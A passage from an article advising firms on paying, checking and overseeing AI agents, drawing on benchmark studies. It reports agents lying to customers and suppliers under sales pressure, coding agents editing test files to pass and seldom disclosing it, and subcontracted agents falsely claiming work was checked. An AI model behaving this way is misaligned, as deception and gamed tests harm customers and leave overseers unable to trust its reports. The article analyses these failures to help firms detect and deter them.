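When the instructions asked only for an accurate answer that followed policy, no reported rate of false claims exceeded 2.1 per cent. The pressure therefore caused most of the lies in the middle column. The researchers count these lies as spontaneous because nobody told the agents to deceive, but the phrase "by any means" comes close to permission. A manager who wants to limit refunds should state which ones the policy forbids rather than ask the agent to avoid refunds in general.

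The rates also depend on what counts as a lie. The opening question shows only that the model knew what the customer was owed, but the score also includes other false claims, such as invented fees. In about a third of the conversations where the agent lied under pressure, it mentioned the correct remedy at some point. Counting only the conversations where it never did lowers the average rate from 21.9 to 14.7 per cent for the 15 models with enough data, and leaves their ranking broadly the same.

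Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were also honest with suppliers in Vending-Bench, but some later models from the same two companies were not, so a firm should not assume that a newer model will be as honest as the one it replaces.

### How should the firm pay a vendor?

Firms often pay human sales agents a percentage of each deal to encourage them to try harder. Shahidi and colleagues point out that software gets no benefit from being paid. An outcome fee can therefore improve results only by changing what the vendor does, such as how it trains or configures the agent. If most unsolved cases come from faults in the firm's own products, the fee mainly moves risk to the vendor, which will charge for bearing it.

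Combining a fixed fee with a smaller outcome fee keeps some reward for effort while reducing the gain from lying. In the example above, the firm could pay the vendor $15,000 a year plus 50 cents for each resolved case. At the same reported volume, the vendor still earns $30,000, but a false claim brings in half as much. If the firm detects one false claim in 20, the penalty must exceed $9.50 to deter lying, down from $19.

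A purely fixed fee suits work that the firm can check directly, such as whether the agent answered every enquiry.

Whatever the fee, the firm should keep control of the success measure. It could count a case as resolved only if its own records show no further contact about the same problem within 30 days. It could also survey a sample of the customers who did not make contact again. The vendor can dispute individual cases, but it should not be able to change the definition or delete conversations. The contract should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, so that the firm can repeat its tests. It should also require the vendor to repay fees for false claims, whether or not the firm can prove intent.

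The same question of control arises when a marketplace supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues call these "bowling-shoe" agents, because the customer uses the venue's equipment instead of bringing its own. These agents are easy to set up and may have better access to the marketplace's data, but the marketplace can steer them towards sellers it prefers. A firm's own agent can compare several marketplaces, but it costs more to set up and a marketplace may restrict its access.

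### What should the firm check?

The firm should check an agent's work directly, because agents often fail to report problems. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks they could not complete as requested. Some models cheated by editing the test file or changing their solution to fit a faulty test. Only 72 of 264 cheating attempts came with a clear explanation of the problem. A manager who read only the final reports would have missed most of the cheating.

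Asking an agent whether it would take shortcuts is not much help either. The same study found only a weak link between how often models said they would take shortcuts and how often they cheated. That estimate is imprecise because it covers only five models and the two parts of the study used different tasks.

Test results from one kind of work may also be a poor guide to how an agent behaves in another. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 120 of these coding attempts, yet it cheated in 11.2 per cent of the tests in *CheatBench* and lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench. The firm therefore needs to test an agent on tasks similar to the job it will do.

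The firm can adapt the method of KnownLieBench by sending in test customers whose entitlements it already knows. It first asks the agent, under neutral instructions, what the customer is owed. The customer then claims it from the agent under the normal instructions. If the agent gets the first answer wrong, the firm should correct its records or use a better model. If the agent answers correctly and then denies the claim, the normal instructions are a more likely cause.

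An agent may recognise such a customer as a test. However, agents in *CheatBench* that said they suspected an honesty test cheated at least as often as the others.

Complaints are a poor substitute for these checks, especially among loyal customers. In KnownLieBench, the 11 models that lied most often under pressure lied at about the same rate however much the customer trusted them. But distrustful customers detected 72 per cent of the lies, and trusting ones only 32 per cent. The researchers programmed trusting customers to check less, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real people. Still, a firm with loyal customers may get few complaints because those customers don't check.

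The number of checks depends on what the manager needs to decide. In the support example, the agent loses money if more than 7.4 per cent of its reported resolutions are false. If the true rate is 10 per cent, a random sample of 100 cases would typically give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 16 per cent, which is too wide to show whether the agent loses money. A sample of 1,000 would narrow it to about 8 to 12 per cent. At $5 a check, the larger sample costs $5,000, much less than the $21,000 the agent loses each year.

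### Bonuses that reward looking away

The employee who supervises the agent may gain from its false reports. Suppose the head of support earns a $10,000 bonus if the agent resolves 60 per cent of the 50,000 cases. The agent reports 30,000 resolutions, just enough for the bonus, but a thorough check would show that it resolved only 27,000 cases, or 54 per cent. She keeps the bonus only if she doesn't order the check, in which case the firm loses $21,000.

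A manager can lead an agent to lie without telling it to, or even knowing that it does, by setting a demanding target and leaving the checks until next year. The dial in the dice game similarly let participants profit from cheating without describing it.

Supervisors who choose agents by their reported results can end up choosing dishonest ones. In one experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

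Basing a supervisor's bonus on verified results would remove her reward for avoiding a check, provided that someone else chooses the sample. The firm could also hold back part of the bonus for a year and reduce it if customers return with unsolved problems. Cutting her pay for each incident she reports would discourage reporting, while rewarding her for each one would encourage her to report trivial incidents. A simpler policy is to treat problems she reports promptly more leniently than those that others discover.

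### When an agent hires another agent

Agents can delegate work too, so the firm may be paying for work by a program it has never tested. In the data-cleaning example, the retailer's purchasing agent hires the supplier's agent for $800. Careful work would cost the supplier $600 and leave it $200. Instead, the supplier's agent hires a subcontractor for $300. The subcontractor's agent makes a quick pass that costs $100 and reports that it checked every record.

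The supplier now earns $500. Its agent can pass on the report without inventing anything, and has a financial reason not to ask questions. The contract can make the supplier refund the $800 whenever the file fails inspection, no matter who did the work. Using this subcontractor then becomes less profitable than careful work once the retailer catches more than 37.5 per cent of bad files. That gives the supplier a reason to check the subcontractor, which the retailer may not know exists.

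Rauba and colleagues explain why a supervising agent cannot monitor everything the agents below it do. Each agent works from its own instructions and documents and can process only a limited amount of text at once. A supervisor that read every document and every step would repeat much of the work it had delegated, and language models tend to miss information in very long texts. Human supervisors face a similar limit, since checking a task may take longer than doing it.

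Errors also accumulate along the chain. If each of three agents passes on an accurate account 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes don't cancel out, the firm receives one about 86 per cent of the time. An agent can also leave out a ban on false claims when it writes instructions for the next.

The manager can limit these risks by requiring approval for subcontractors, repeating essential bans at each stage and setting a spending limit for the whole chain. The firm should receive the original evidence, such as the log of checked records, along with each agent's summary. It can then test the last report in the chain without questioning every agent above it.

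### Would another agent have got better terms?

An honest agent can still represent the firm badly, and the firm may not notice. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 employees who wanted to trade personal belongings. In December 2025, each had a $100 budget and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy or sell, and at what prices. Their agents then negotiated over Slack without further human help. The agents agreed on 186 trades, worth just over $4,000, in the market whose deals the employees carried out.

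Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given an average price of about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

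After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people were represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, without knowing which was which. Of these, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

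The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence on prices. Even if 70 per cent of people preferred the Opus results, a survey of 28 would have only about an even chance of showing a statistically significant difference. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, ratings from disadvantaged Haiku buyers and sellers would have partly cancelled each other out. A clear majority ranked their Opus results higher, but chance could easily explain that.

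A firm has less information than these participants, who saw the results of all four markets. It could assign a random tenth of its routine purchases to a different model or an employee, then compare prices for similar goods. Random assignment is important because a manager might otherwise give the harder negotiations to the agent that seems better.

The firm should also read some of the negotiations. If it only compared prices, it would credit the agent for a discount won with a false quote, as in Vending-Bench.

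Telling an agent to bargain hard may not help. In *Project Deal*, items from sellers who asked for aggressive tactics sold for about $6 more, but almost all of the difference came from higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay significantly less. The participants were colleagues trading small items through one company's models, so tougher tactics might work elsewhere. *Project Deal* also found that the stronger model gets better deals, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells the model.

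Representing an owner well takes more than getting a good price. One agent bought its owner the same model of snowboard he already had. The interviews before trading had lasted less than ten minutes, and nobody could correct the agents once trading began.

### Can an honest firm compete with a dishonest one?

Yang and colleagues found that AI buyers often prefer listings with invented features, so an honest firm can lose sales if its rivals lie. Suppose two firms compete for 100 customers, each worth $50 in profit. If both firms are honest, each gets 50 customers. If both lie, ten customers distrust the market and leave, and each firm gets 45. If only one lies, it gets 60. The table shows how much a firm earns from one round of sales.

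| | Rival is honest | Rival lies |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is honest | $2,500 | $2,000 |
| Firm lies | $3,000 | $2,250 |

A firm earns more by lying, whatever its rival does, but if both lie, each earns $250 less than if both were honest. Shahidi and colleagues describe a similar problem with job applications. Each applicant gains by having an agent send more applications, but many employers now receive several times as many and find it harder to choose.

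Repeat business can make honesty profitable even against a lying rival. Suppose 80 per cent of the honest firm's customers return each year, but only 40 per cent of misled customers do. If N customers buy in the first year and a share r of each year's customers return the next year, they make N/(1 − r) purchases in total. An honest firm facing a lying rival can expect 40/0.2 = 200 purchases, worth $10,000. If it lied too, it could expect 45/0.6 = 75, worth $3,750. The firm earns $250 less in the first year by being honest, but is ahead by the end of the second.

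This advantage disappears if customers never learn that the firm misled them. If 80 per cent of customers return whether or not the firm lies, lying brings in 225 purchases, compared with 200 for honesty. A firm can therefore be honest on its own without losing sales if customers discover the truth, come back often and can tell the firm apart from its rivals. Refunds tied to claims that buyers can test would help it stand out, for the same reason that warrants do.

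A firm can require its own agents to report to it honestly without any cooperation from rivals. A retailer gains nothing when its purchasing agent falsely reports that it inspected a file, whatever its competitors do.

Common rules are necessary when customers buy only once, cannot judge quality or cannot tell honest sellers from dishonest ones. In the two-firm example, an expected penalty above $500 for lying would make honesty the better choice for each firm, whatever the other did. The penalty has to apply to both firms, because if it applied only in the honest firm's home country or marketplace, a rival elsewhere could keep lying and take the honest firm's customers.

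A marketplace operator could impose the penalty, but it may have little reason to act early. If it earns a commission on each sale, it loses nothing when one firm's lies move customers from a competitor, because the total is still 100 sales. Its income falls only when both firms lie and buyers start to leave. Large buyers can press the operator to act sooner by refusing to use marketplaces that don't test sellers' claims. Customers who buy only once lack this bargaining power, so they are more likely to need a regulator.
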